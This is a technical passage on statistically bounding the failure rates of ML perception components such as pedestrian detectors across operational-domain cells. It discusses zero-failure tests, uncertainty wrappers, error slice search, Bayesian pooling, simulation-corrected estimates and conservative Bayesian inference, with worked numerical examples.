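Checking the hypothesis of uniformity takes more data than establishing the bound. A test with no failures always looks uniform, because no part of it has any failures. Suppose the detector misses 0.5 percent of pedestrians in one half of the cell and 1.5 percent in the other. For an 80 percent chance of finding this difference with an ordinary comparison of two proportions at the 5 percent level, the testers need about 1,550 inputs from each half, which in total is about ten times the size of the zero-failure test. A smaller test that finds no significant difference is therefore poor evidence of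 uniformity.

Measurements by Patel and Jung suggest that such differences are common. They divided car detections into near and far at the median distance, which was about 35 metres on KITTI. Far detections were wrong 76 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for near ones. Within the near cell, the share of wrong detections among those the threshold accepted also grew with distance. Moving the border or adding a third distance band would reduce this variation but not remove it.

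Splitting by distance can also put one frame in two cells, because Patel and Jung assign the distance to each detection and a frame can contain both near and far cars. Their rule that a limit holding in every cell holds under any mix of cells then no longer applies, since it assumes that each frame falls in exactly one cell.

Wiesbrock admits that testers can hardly carry out the refinement systematically with realistic resources, and recommends making the model as fine as they can manage. That is good advice for an overall estimate, where finer classes help to reproduce the mix on the road, but anyone who needs a bound in each class must test another 299 inputs for every class added.

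### Trees that choose the splits

A program can choose the splits from data. An uncertainty wrapper, for example, is a layer around a trained model that gives each output an upper bound on the probability that it is wrong. The wrapper uses a decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of properties, such as how heavy the rain is, into groups called leaves. Each leaf is a cell, and the tree's splits separate inputs by how often the model is wrong.

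Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, tested one on a network that recognises German traffic signs. They had 1,307 series of about 30 images, each showing a sign as a car approaches it, and used software to add nine kinds of defect, including rain, darkness, haze and dirt on the lens. The procedure had three steps:

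1. They built the tree on training data, with at most eight questions on the way to any leaf.
2. They ran separate calibration data through the tree and merged leaves until each held at least 200 calibration images.
3. They computed an upper bound for each leaf from its calibration images at 99.9 percent confidence.

Using separate calibration data keeps the bounds valid, because those images played no part in placing the tree's borders. Merging small leaves doesn't change this, because the merging rule depends only on the number of images in a leaf and not on the errors among them. Groß and colleagues also drew the conditions for the calibration and test images from 2.7 million realistic settings based on weather records and street locations, so heavy rain was about as common in the data as on German roads.

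The best version combined the network's answers over successive images of the same sign by majority vote. For 65.9 percent of the cases, the wrapper bounded the error rate of the combined answers at 0.72 percent. The combined answers were wrong in 5.57 percent of all cases, so if the bound is right, they were wrong at least about 15 percent of the time in the remaining third. A single cell for all traffic signs would have hidden this roughly twentyfold difference.

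A leaf needs many images to have a low bound. At 99.9 percent confidence, a leaf with 200 images and no errors cannot have a bound below 3.4 percent, and a bound of 0.72 percent takes at least 956 images without an error. Groß and colleagues had about 110,000 calibration images after shortening each series to ten, but all of them came from 392 recorded series, each repeated under 28 settings, and successive images of one sign are far from independent. Even a leaf that contained all 392 series without an error would have a bound of 1.7 percent if each series counted once. The published 0.72 percent therefore depends on counting images of the same sign as separate evidence.

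Smaller data sets require coarser trees. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) describes wrappers for a model that sorts biological cells into types. At 99 percent confidence, its method removes leaves with fewer than 200 data points for lymphocytes, a kind of white blood cell, and fewer than 50 for the other types. A leaf with 200 points can reach a bound of 2.3 percent at best, and a leaf with 50 points can reach 8.8 percent, so neither could meet a 1 percent limit.

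Leaves also have sharp borders. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, point out that a slight change in one property can move an input to a leaf with a very different uncertainty. They built five alternatives into the wrapper. All five smoothed the estimates but were harder to interpret than a tree and took more computing time. The pedestrian example's cells have the same defect. When drizzle turns into what the annotators call rain, the bound jumps from the night-dry value to the night-rain value, while the detector's performance probably changes gradually.

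A vehicle can act on a leaf or a cell only if it recognises it while driving. Patel and Jung note that a car can read the distance from the detector's own box, but needs a rain signal to apply a separate threshold in rain, and that this signal's errors must count towards the failure limit. If the car cannot tell an unlit rural road from a lit one, a separate bound for unlit rural roads is still useful to the engineers, but the car can't use it to decide when to slow down.

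### Searching for the parts that fail

Testers can also search the detector's failures for error slices, which are groups of similar inputs on which a model fails unusually often. Many search methods label each image with attributes and compare error rates across all combinations of them. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that these methods miss failures that depend on how objects relate to each other, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person or a rubbish container that looks like a truck.

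Their method has a language model propose plain-language descriptions of possible failures, partly from general knowledge and partly from captions of the images. A second model, which handles both images and text, scores how well each object fits each description. The method keeps a description if the error rate rises with this score.

To compare search methods, researchers ran four object detectors on about 12,000 public images and collected the errors. Three researchers sorted the errors into 21 groups for object detection. Annotators spent 1,500 hours assigning individual objects to these groups and to 21 more for image segmentation, a related task.

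| | Sentences (Zhang and colleagues) | Attribute combinations (HiBug2) |
|---|---|---|
| Groups proposed | 102 | 3,666 |
| Proposed groups that matched a known one | 74% | 36% |
| Known groups found | 90% | 71% |
| Correct among the ten best-fitting objects | 73% | 63% |

A language model judged whether a proposed group matched a known one, so the middle two rows are only as reliable as its judgment. The benchmark is also easier than real use because Zhang and colleagues replaced all errors outside the known groups with correct answers, which leaves no scattered mistakes to interfere with the search.

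The search can also help improve a detector. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector further, giving extra weight to images of partly hidden bicycles. Its average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary further training on bicycle images.

With 3,666 combinations to compare, many harmless ones would look bad by chance, so a claim about the failure rate of a group found by searching needs new data.

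Groups that no search can find, because the data contain too few examples, matter more for a safety argument. Zhang and colleagues say that failures may stay hidden if the data under-represent them, and they had too few examples to confirm or reject one of their own proposals, cars heavily hidden by trees. The zero-failure formula shows how small a group a test can reveal. A group with share q and failure rate f produces at least one miss among n random inputs with probability 1 − (1 − q × f)^n, which reaches 95 percent when q × f is about 3/n. One miss rarely reveals a pattern, though, and a 95 percent chance of at least three misses requires q × f to be about 6.3/n.

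The table gives the smallest share of the cell that a group can make up and still show up with this probability, first for one miss and then for three.

| Random inputs from the cell | Detector always misses the group | Misses half of it | Misses a fifth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1.0% / 2.1% | 2.0% / 4.2% | 5.0% / 11% |
| 773 | 0.4% / 0.8% | 0.8% / 1.6% | 1.9% / 4.1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% / 0.2% | 0.2% / 0.4% | 0.5% / 1.1% |

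The unlit rural roads would produce three or more misses 94 percent of the time in a test of 299 inputs with the right proportions, but only 2 percent of the time in the test set, where they make up 1 percent of the inputs.

### Cells small enough to share one answer

Another approach makes the cells so small that all inputs in a cell must have the same correct answer. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues propose this for classifiers, which assign each input to one of several categories. They use results on local robustness, which is how stable a model's answer is under small changes to the input.

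Dong and colleagues ask what fraction of the small changes within a given distance of an image make the model wrong. This fraction is the failure rate of a tiny cell around the image. Earlier work on robustness usually asked whether any such change makes the model wrong, which Dong and colleagues consider too strict because hardly any network passes that test everywhere and every application tolerates some risk. They combine the cells' failure rates with how often each kind of input occurs in use, which they call the operational profile, to get the probability that the model misclassifies a random input.

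Once a person has labelled one image, a computer can produce thousands of slightly altered copies with the same label, so testing such a cell with 299 or 2,995 inputs takes computing time but no further labelling. The copies must be close enough to the original that the correct label cannot change. Dong and colleagues derive the maximum distance from how far apart images of different categories are.

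The difficulty is the number of cells. If testers split the brightness range of every pixel in a 28 by 28 grey image in two, they get 2^784 cells, or about 10²³⁶. A data set can reach only a tiny fraction of them, so the result depends on a statistical model of how the operational inputs spread over the rest. Dong and colleagues extended their method to make it scale, and tried it on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle.

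Altered copies of recorded frames could show whether the pedestrian detector is sensitive to noise or slight changes in brightness. They would not help with the rural roads, because no small change turns a frame of a lit crossing into one of an unlit road, and 1,000 altered copies of each of 299 frames still show only 299 scenes.

### When a split is worth its inputs

Splitting a cell does not help a clean test if the testers can draw inputs at random from real rainy nights and need only the cell's average failure rate. Dividing 299 clean inputs equally between two parts raises the bound in each from 1 to 2 percent, and dividing them among ten raises it to 9.5 percent. Splitting helps when the test mix doesn't match real conditions, when a part matters on its own, or when the failures are concentrated in one part.

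The table compares ways of supporting a 1 percent limit on the failure rate for night-rain when the sample has the wrong mix of roads, with 3 frames from unlit rural roads and 296 from elsewhere. The last column gives the chance that a good detector, with a failure rate of 0.2 percent on every kind of road, passes without a miss.

| Remedy | Clean inputs | What the testers must know | Good detector passes |
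|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a new random sample from operation | 299 | how to reach all rainy nights equally | 55% |
| Add 27 rural frames and weight the two parts | 326 | the rural share | 52% |
| Require 1 percent in each of the two parts | 598 | where the border runs | 30% |
| Multiply the bound by the largest ratio, 10 | 2,995 | an upper limit for the ratio | 0.2% |

With only the 3 rural frames, the joint bound for the cell is 6.3 percent, because a detector that misses 63 percent of the pedestrians on rural roads still has a 5 percent chance of finding all three. The 27 additional frames lower the bound to just under 1 percent. Of the repairs that add frames, this one needs the fewest, but its bound depends on the rural share. If rural roads make up 20 percent of rainy nights instead of 10, the bound is 1.9 percent. Requiring a 1 percent bound in each part takes nearly twice as many frames,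 but the cell's bound is then 1 percent for any share. The ratio is a last resort for testers who cannot record new frames, since even a good detector almost never passes.

Splitting can also let developers keep most of a cell in which the detector did badly. Suppose it misses 20 of 2,000 random night-rain inputs. The bound is 1.45 percent, so the cell fails. Now suppose the testers had defined unlit rural roads as a separate part beforehand, and all 20 misses are among that part's 200 inputs. That part has a bound of about 14 percent, while the other 1,800 inputs have no misses and a bound of 0.17 percent. The developers can then exclude unlit rural roads on rainy nights from the ODD, provided that the car recognises them, and keep nine tenths of the cell. If the misses had been spread evenly, both parts would still have failed.

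Before splitting a cell further, testers can work out how much a part could add to the overall failure rate. Unlit rural roads on rainy nights make up 10 percent of a cell with a share of 0.05, so they account for 0.5 percent of operation. If the detector always failed there, those failures would use up half of the 1 percent allowance, which justifies 299 more inputs. The same roads in night-fog account for 0.1 percent of operation and could add at most 0.1 percentage points, so a separate test there would be hard to justify for the overall limit. If the limit must hold in every cell, night-fog already needs 299 inputs of its own, and splitting off the rural roads would require another 299 from a condition that occurs in one frame out of 1,000.

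## Cells with too few test inputs

Foggy nights make up 1 percent of the pedestrian detector's operation. Testers who collect inputs at random therefore need about 29,900 inputs to get an average of 299 from the night-fog cell, and about 33,000 to be 95 percent sure of getting that many. At the two pedestrian frames per kilometre assumed earlier, collecting 29,900 frames takes about 15,000 kilometres of driving. By then the testers also have about 17,900 frames from dry days, sixty times what they need for that cell.

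They have several ways out, and each supports a different claim.

| Option | Clean night-fog inputs | Random inputs that yield them | Claim about foggy nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect at random | 299 | 29,900 | at most 1% |
| Record foggy nights on purpose | 299 | none needed | at most 1%, if the recordings match ordinary foggy nights |
| Merge with day-fog | about 75 | 7,500 | at most 4% |
| Merge with night-rain | about 50 | 5,000 | at most 6% |
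| Loosen the limit to 12% | 24 | 2,400 | at most 12% |
| Remove the cell from the ODD | 29, to test a fog sensor | 2,900 | none |

### Recording, merging, loosening and excluding

Targeted recording is the only way to fill a cell faster without weakening the claim. For a cell of dark, foggy scenes, the team can send cars out when fog is forecast, or have a fleet save frames whenever it is dark and foggy. Both methods can make the inputs in the cell unrepresentative. A crew that always drives to the same river valley records one kind of road, and a fleet that saves frames only when the fog lamps are on misses light fog.

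The number of frames needed also depends on how many nights they come from. If two frames from different sequences of the same night have a correlation of 0.02, matching 299 independent frames takes 73 frames from each of ten foggy nights or 21 from each of twenty, with every frame from a different sequence, and no number of frames from only five nights is enough.

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a medical test set of 5,000 patients that includes 620 women over 80 but only 6 Hispanic women over 80. Analysts tend to drop groups this small or merge them into a catch-all category, which can hide a problem specific to one group. In the pedestrian example, night-rain and night-fog together make up 6 percent of operation. Even if 299 random inputs from the merged cell produce no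 failures, the failure rate on foggy nights could still be 6 percent, because foggy nights make up only a sixth of the cell.

The merged test also needs inputs from each original cell in the right proportions. Testers who already have 299 clean night-rain inputs and 20 clean night-fog inputs can't just add them up, because the joint bound on the merged cell's failure rate is 2.3 percent. They also have to decide to merge before they see the results, or they could hide a failed cell by merging it with a good one.

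A looser limit on a cell's failure rate proportionally reduces the number of test inputs the cell needs. The uneven limits in the first section allowed the detector to miss up to 12 percent of pedestrians on foggy nights, and showing that it meets this limit takes 24 inputs with no misses. A limit of 100 percent would need no inputs, but foggy nights would then use up the entire 1 percent allowance for all driving.

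If foggy nights are removed from the ODD, the car must recognise them and stop driving itself, so the developers need evidence that the fog sensor works. If the sensor recognises fog in all of 29 independent foggy-night inputs, it misses at most 10 percent of such inputs at 95 percent confidence. Even a detector that always fails in unrecognised fog would then add only about 0.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The car still needs the detector for the minute or two between the onset of fog and a safe stop.

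### Letting cells inform each other

A hierarchical Bayesian model can use results from well-tested cells to help estimate a sparse one. It treats the cells' failure rates as draws from a common distribution, which it estimates from all the cells. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) illustrates this with three tasks of 200, 10,000 and 20,000 test items, where the model stabilizes the estimate for the smallest task.

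Suppose that, based on the well-tested cells, failure rates appear to follow a Beta(1, 99) distribution, which has a mean of 1 percent. Used as a prior, this distribution has the same weight as 100 test inputs, so it largely determines the estimate for a cell with 20 inputs and hardly affects the estimate for one with 2,000.

| Night-fog result | Observed rate | Upper bound from night-fog alone | Pooled estimate | Pooled upper bound |
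|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 misses in 20 | 0% | 13.9% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| 2 misses in 20 | 10% | 28% | 2.5% | 5.2% |
| 200 misses in 2,000 | 10% | 11.2% | 9.6% | 10.6% |

The model pulls the second result from 10 percent to 2.5 percent. This adjustment, called shrinkage, makes estimates more accurate on average if the cells are alike. But the pooled bounds are 95 percent reliable only across cells drawn from the common distribution. If foggy nights are an exception, with a true rate of 10 percent, the pooled bound reaches 10 percent only with at least 7 misses in 20 inputs. That happens in about 2 of 1,000 tests, so the bound is almost always too low for the cell that matters most.

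Pooled intervals can be too narrow even when the data are structured much as the model assumes. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), a paper on school assessments for small groups of pupils, reports a simulation of this kind. The 95 percent intervals from its hierarchical model contained the true value only 72 percent of the time.

Regression on attributes is a more specific way of pooling. The model gives night one effect and fog another, and predicts the rate for foggy nights by combining them. Suppose the testers have these results, with rain left out for simplicity:

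| Cell | Inputs | Misses | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| day-dry | 2,000 | 4 | 0.2% |
| night-dry | 2,000 | 8 | 0.4% |
| day-fog | 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% |
| night-fog | 20 | 2 | 10% |

Night doubles the failure rate on dry roads, and fog doubles it by day. Without any night-fog inputs, a model in which effects multiply would predict a rate of 0.8 percent for foggy nights. Suppose the car's headlights light up the fog and hide people behind it, so the true rate is 10 percent. This is an interaction, a combined effect that neither attribute shows alone. Fitted to all four rows, the model without an interaction estimates 2.2 percent for night-fog. If the 20 night-fog inputs contain no miss, which has a 12 percent chance, the model estimates 0.7 percent, and the cell appears to meet the limit.

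Adding an interaction term for night and fog removes the error, but the other cells then no longer help estimate the night-fog rate, because only the 20 night-fog inputs can determine that term. Testing whether the term is needed can easily miss a real interaction. The simple model predicts a rate of 0.8 percent, so two or more misses in 20 inputs would reject it at the 5 percent level. A true rate of 10 percent produces that many misses 61 percent of the time, but a rate of 3 percent, three times the limit, does so only 12 percent of the time.

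Two studies of medical prediction models measured both the gains and the danger of pooling data across subgroups. *Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021) modelled a classifier's scores for patients using age, sex, race and other data. The study drew 10,000 people from a simulated population of 5 million and compared the estimates for each subgroup with the true values. Pooling helped most in the smallest groups. But when the simulated scores depended on interactions between the patient variables, a model without interactions estimated one accuracy measure much less accurately than the raw subgroup data did, even in some of the larger groups. When there were no interactions, the simpler model did better than one that included them all.

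Miller and colleagues propose checking how well the model predicts held-out scores in each subgroup, and using the raw estimate where it predicts poorly. The check exposed the models that lacked interactions. But a night-fog cell with 20 inputs provides little data for this check, and the method needs a score for every case, which a detector doesn't provide for a person it misses.

Herlihy and colleagues' model has a term for every cell as well as terms for single attributes, so it can represent any interaction. A penalty pulls all the terms towards zero. Without a penalty the model returns each cell's raw rate, and with a very large one it gives every cell the same rate. They choose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, which tests the fit on parts of the data held back from fitting.

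They tried this on hospital records of diabetes patients, split into 32 groups by race, age and sex. Over 20 random samples of 5,000 admissions, the estimates were much more accurate than the raw ones for groups of 25 or fewer. Their confidence intervals were up to 20 percent narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. The intervals from Miller and colleagues' method were narrower still but missed the true value too often.

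A 20 percent narrower interval is equivalent to having about 56 percent more data, so 20 foggy-night frames would count as about 31, still far short of 299. Herlihy and colleagues also averaged coverage over all groups, so a good average could hide poor coverage in one unusual group. They found no significant difference between groups in one error rate, and rightly attributed this to small samples instead of concluding that the rates were equal. Pooled estimates are useful for deciding where to record next, but a safety argument that relies on them to bound the failure rate on foggy nights also needs evidence that foggy nights behave like the other cells.

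### CUBICS: a separate belief for each cell

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, don't pool at all. Their method divides the ODD into situations, which are cells, and keeps a Bayesian estimate for each one that changes as results come in from tests or from cars that run the component without acting on its output. They write each estimate in subjective logic, a notation that divides belief into three parts adding up to 1. With r successes and s failures, these are

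belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

The expected success rate is the belief plus the product of the base rate and the uncertainty. The base rate is the success rate the assessor would assume without any data, normally 0.5. With that value, the result is the same as with a Beta(1, 1) prior.

When it is uncertain which situation the car is in, CUBICS splits the test result among the possible situations according to their probabilities. If a failure occurs when the probability of rain is 80 percent, it adds 0.8 failures to the rain count and 0.2 to the dry count. CUBICS then combines the estimates for each situation into one overall estimate, weighted by how often each occurs. In a simulated test with eight situations and 5,000 trials, the estimates converged on the known failure rates but remained uncertain for rare situations.

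Herd and colleagues then tested the object detector YOLOv12 on the 10,000 validation images of BDD100K, a public collection of driving scenes. They counted each annotated person as one trial.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
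| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The detector found fewer than a quarter of the 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk, which is not visible in the pooled rate. Herd and colleagues list this as a case where performance looks adequate but the data are thin. However, their counts suggest that performance is poor. If the 22 people were independent trials, a detector with a success rate of 65 percent would find five or fewer of them only about 6 times in 100,000. Several of them may appear in the same image, which would weaken this evidence.

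The combined estimate over all situations equals the pooled one, 0.653, but its uncertainty is 21 times as large, about what it would be if the testers had seen 1,150 people instead of 24,650. Herd and colleagues conclude that the pooled figure can be overconfident. It certainly is for individual situations, but not necessarily for the average, because a plain count from a random sample can bound the average just as it can for a mixed cell. The extra uncertainty comes from subjective logic's rules for combining opinions. BDD100K may well differ from the conditions a given car operates in, but the extra uncertainty doesn't measure that difference.

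The prior matters little where data are plentiful. Changing the base rate from 0.1 to 0.9 moved the expected success rate from 0.6499 to 0.6503 for clear days, but from 0.217 to 0.283 for fog at dawn or dusk. The text describes the latter shift as roughly 3 percent, the distance from the middle value to either end. Near a strict limit, the base rate can determine whether a cell seems to pass. After 20 foggy-night inputs without a failure, the pedestrian detector's expected failure rate would be 8.2 percent with a base rate of 0.1, 4.5 percent with 0.5 and 0.9 percent with 0.9, so the cell would seem to meet a 1 percent limit only with the highest of the three base rates.

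When the test data contained only one foggy-night truck and the detector missed it, CUBICS gave an expected success rate of 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67, whereas a plain count gives 0 percent. In another experiment, Herd and colleagues assigned up to half of the clear-day results to the wrong situation. Even a few misplaced results made the sparse foggy cell look better, because it had so little data. They acknowledge that a realistic ODD would have many sparse cells in which the prior dominates, and suggest hierarchical models as a remedy, though these carry the risks of pooling.

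### Simulated inputs checked against real ones

A team can also generate the missing inputs. *Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026) darkens real photographs with a physical model of camera noise to test person detection at light levels for which real images are scarce. By most measures, the detector's behaviour on these images was indistinguishable from its behaviour on real dark images. Fog seems harder to imitate. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), detectors trained only on synthetic fog did not convincingly outperform detectors trained on clear weather when tested on real fog. That experiment concerned training, but it suggests that testers can't assume failure rates in synthetic fog match those in real fog.

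Prediction-powered inference corrects simulated results with a few real ones. The testers reproduce some real scenes in the simulator, run the detector on both versions of each and use the difference to correct a much larger simulated test:

estimate = failure rate in the large simulated test + (real failure rate − simulated failure rate on the pairs).

Suppose the detector misses 2 percent of 10,000 simulated foggy-night scenes. On 200 paired scenes, it misses 6 real pedestrians (3 percent) and 2 simulated ones (1 percent). The estimated real miss rate is 2 + (3 − 1) = 4 percent, which is higher than the 3 percent from real data because the 200 scenes were easier than average in the simulator. If the pairs are a random sample of the scenes, adding the difference between the real and simulated rates removes the simulator's bias on average, however inaccurate the simulator is.

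Precision depends on how well simulated and real outcomes agree scene by scene. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, multiply the simulated results by a weight and derive the variance under the best weight. For n pairs, k further simulated scenes and a correlation ρ between the two outcomes, the variance is that of n real results multiplied by

1 − ρ² × k/(k + n).

Even with unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.5 between real and simulated results reduces the number of real inputs needed by only a quarter, and a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by 9 percent. If a detector misses 1 percent of real scenes and 1 percent of simulated scenes, and half of the misses are in the same scenes, the correlation is 0.49. The formula for the estimate gives the simulated results a weight of 1. At that weight, if real and simulated results vary equally, simulation helps only when the correlation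 is above about 0.5, so it would not help with this detector.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested the idea on a robot arm that picks up objects. They used 60 paired trials and up to 2,100 additional simulated ones, and computed intervals that are valid at any sample size. For one control program, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by about a quarter. For another, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was about a fifth. When they left out the hardest of four starting positions, the second program's correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation no longer reduced the number of real trials needed.

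That last result is a concern for anyone who wants to fill a single cell with simulated scenes, because a simulator can accurately predict that foggy nights are harder than dry days and still fail to predict which foggy-night scenes the detector will miss.

The weight introduces errors if testers estimate it from few pairs. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Free Lunch* that the weighted method does worse than real data alone when the correlation is too low for the sample size. For normally distributed results, the threshold is 1/√(n − 2), or 0.2 with 27 pairs. In a test on protein data with 20 labels, the usual intervals contained the true value only 87 percent of the time. Estimating the weight on one half of the data and applying it to the other restored coverage to about the level of real labels alone.

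Simulation helps least with the zero-failure test. A detector that fails on 3 percent of real foggy nights, but never in the simulator, has a nearly 5 percent chance of producing no misses on 100 pairs, however many simulated scenes are added. A bound that is valid for every possible simulator therefore can't go below about 3 percent, which is what 100 real inputs give alone. A 1 percent limit still takes 299 real inputs. Each new version of the detector also needs fresh pairs because, as *Physical AI* (2026) points out for robots, an updated system may reach conditions where nobody has checked the simulator.

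### Using only the prior knowledge one can defend

Testers who use fewer than 299 real inputs must add an assumption. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that a complete prior distribution usually assumes more than the assessor knows, and that these extra assumptions can determine the result when there are few or no failures. An assessor can more easily defend a single statement such as "I am 80 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000". Conservative Bayesian inference uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least confidence after the test.

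For a test without failures, the worst prior is easy to find. Let θ be the prior confidence that the failure rate is at most a goal ε, which lies below the limit L. A clean test favours low failure rates, so the least helpful place for the probability θ is exactly at ε. The least helpful place for the remaining 1 − θ is just above L, where a bad detector is most likely to survive. After n clean inputs, the confidence that the rate is at most L is then at least

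θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − L)ⁿ).

With L at 1 percent and ε at 0.1 percent, reaching 95 percent takes these numbers:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 0.1% | Clean inputs needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 419 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |
| 95% | 0 |

At 80 percent prior confidence, the assessor saves 126 of the 299 foggy-night inputs. Below about 56 percent, the method needs more inputs than the zero-failure test, although the two kinds of confidence mean different things. The goal, ε, must also be well below the limit. With ε at 0.5 percent, a prior confidence of 80 percent requires 310 inputs, more than the original 299.

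A single miss can greatly lower the confidence that the detector meets the limit. Zhao and colleagues extend the method to tests with failures, for which the assessor must also state the lowest possible failure rate. If that rate is one in a million and the detector misses one of the 173 pedestrians, the worst prior puts the 80 percent on a nearly perfect detector, which would hardly ever miss anyone, so the confidence drops to 0.2 percent. If the lowest possible rate is 0.05 percent, the confidence after one miss is 51 percent.

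Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior confidence on simulation, verification of the design or how often similar systems have performed as well as their developers believed. For foggy nights, an earlier version of the detector with a long record in real fog would be a strong basis. A developer who bases the 80 percent on results from foggy days and dry nights makes the same assumption as the regression without an interaction. If that assumption is wrong and the true failure rate is just over 1 percent, the detector still has about an 18 percent chance of processing 173 foggy-night inputs without a miss.
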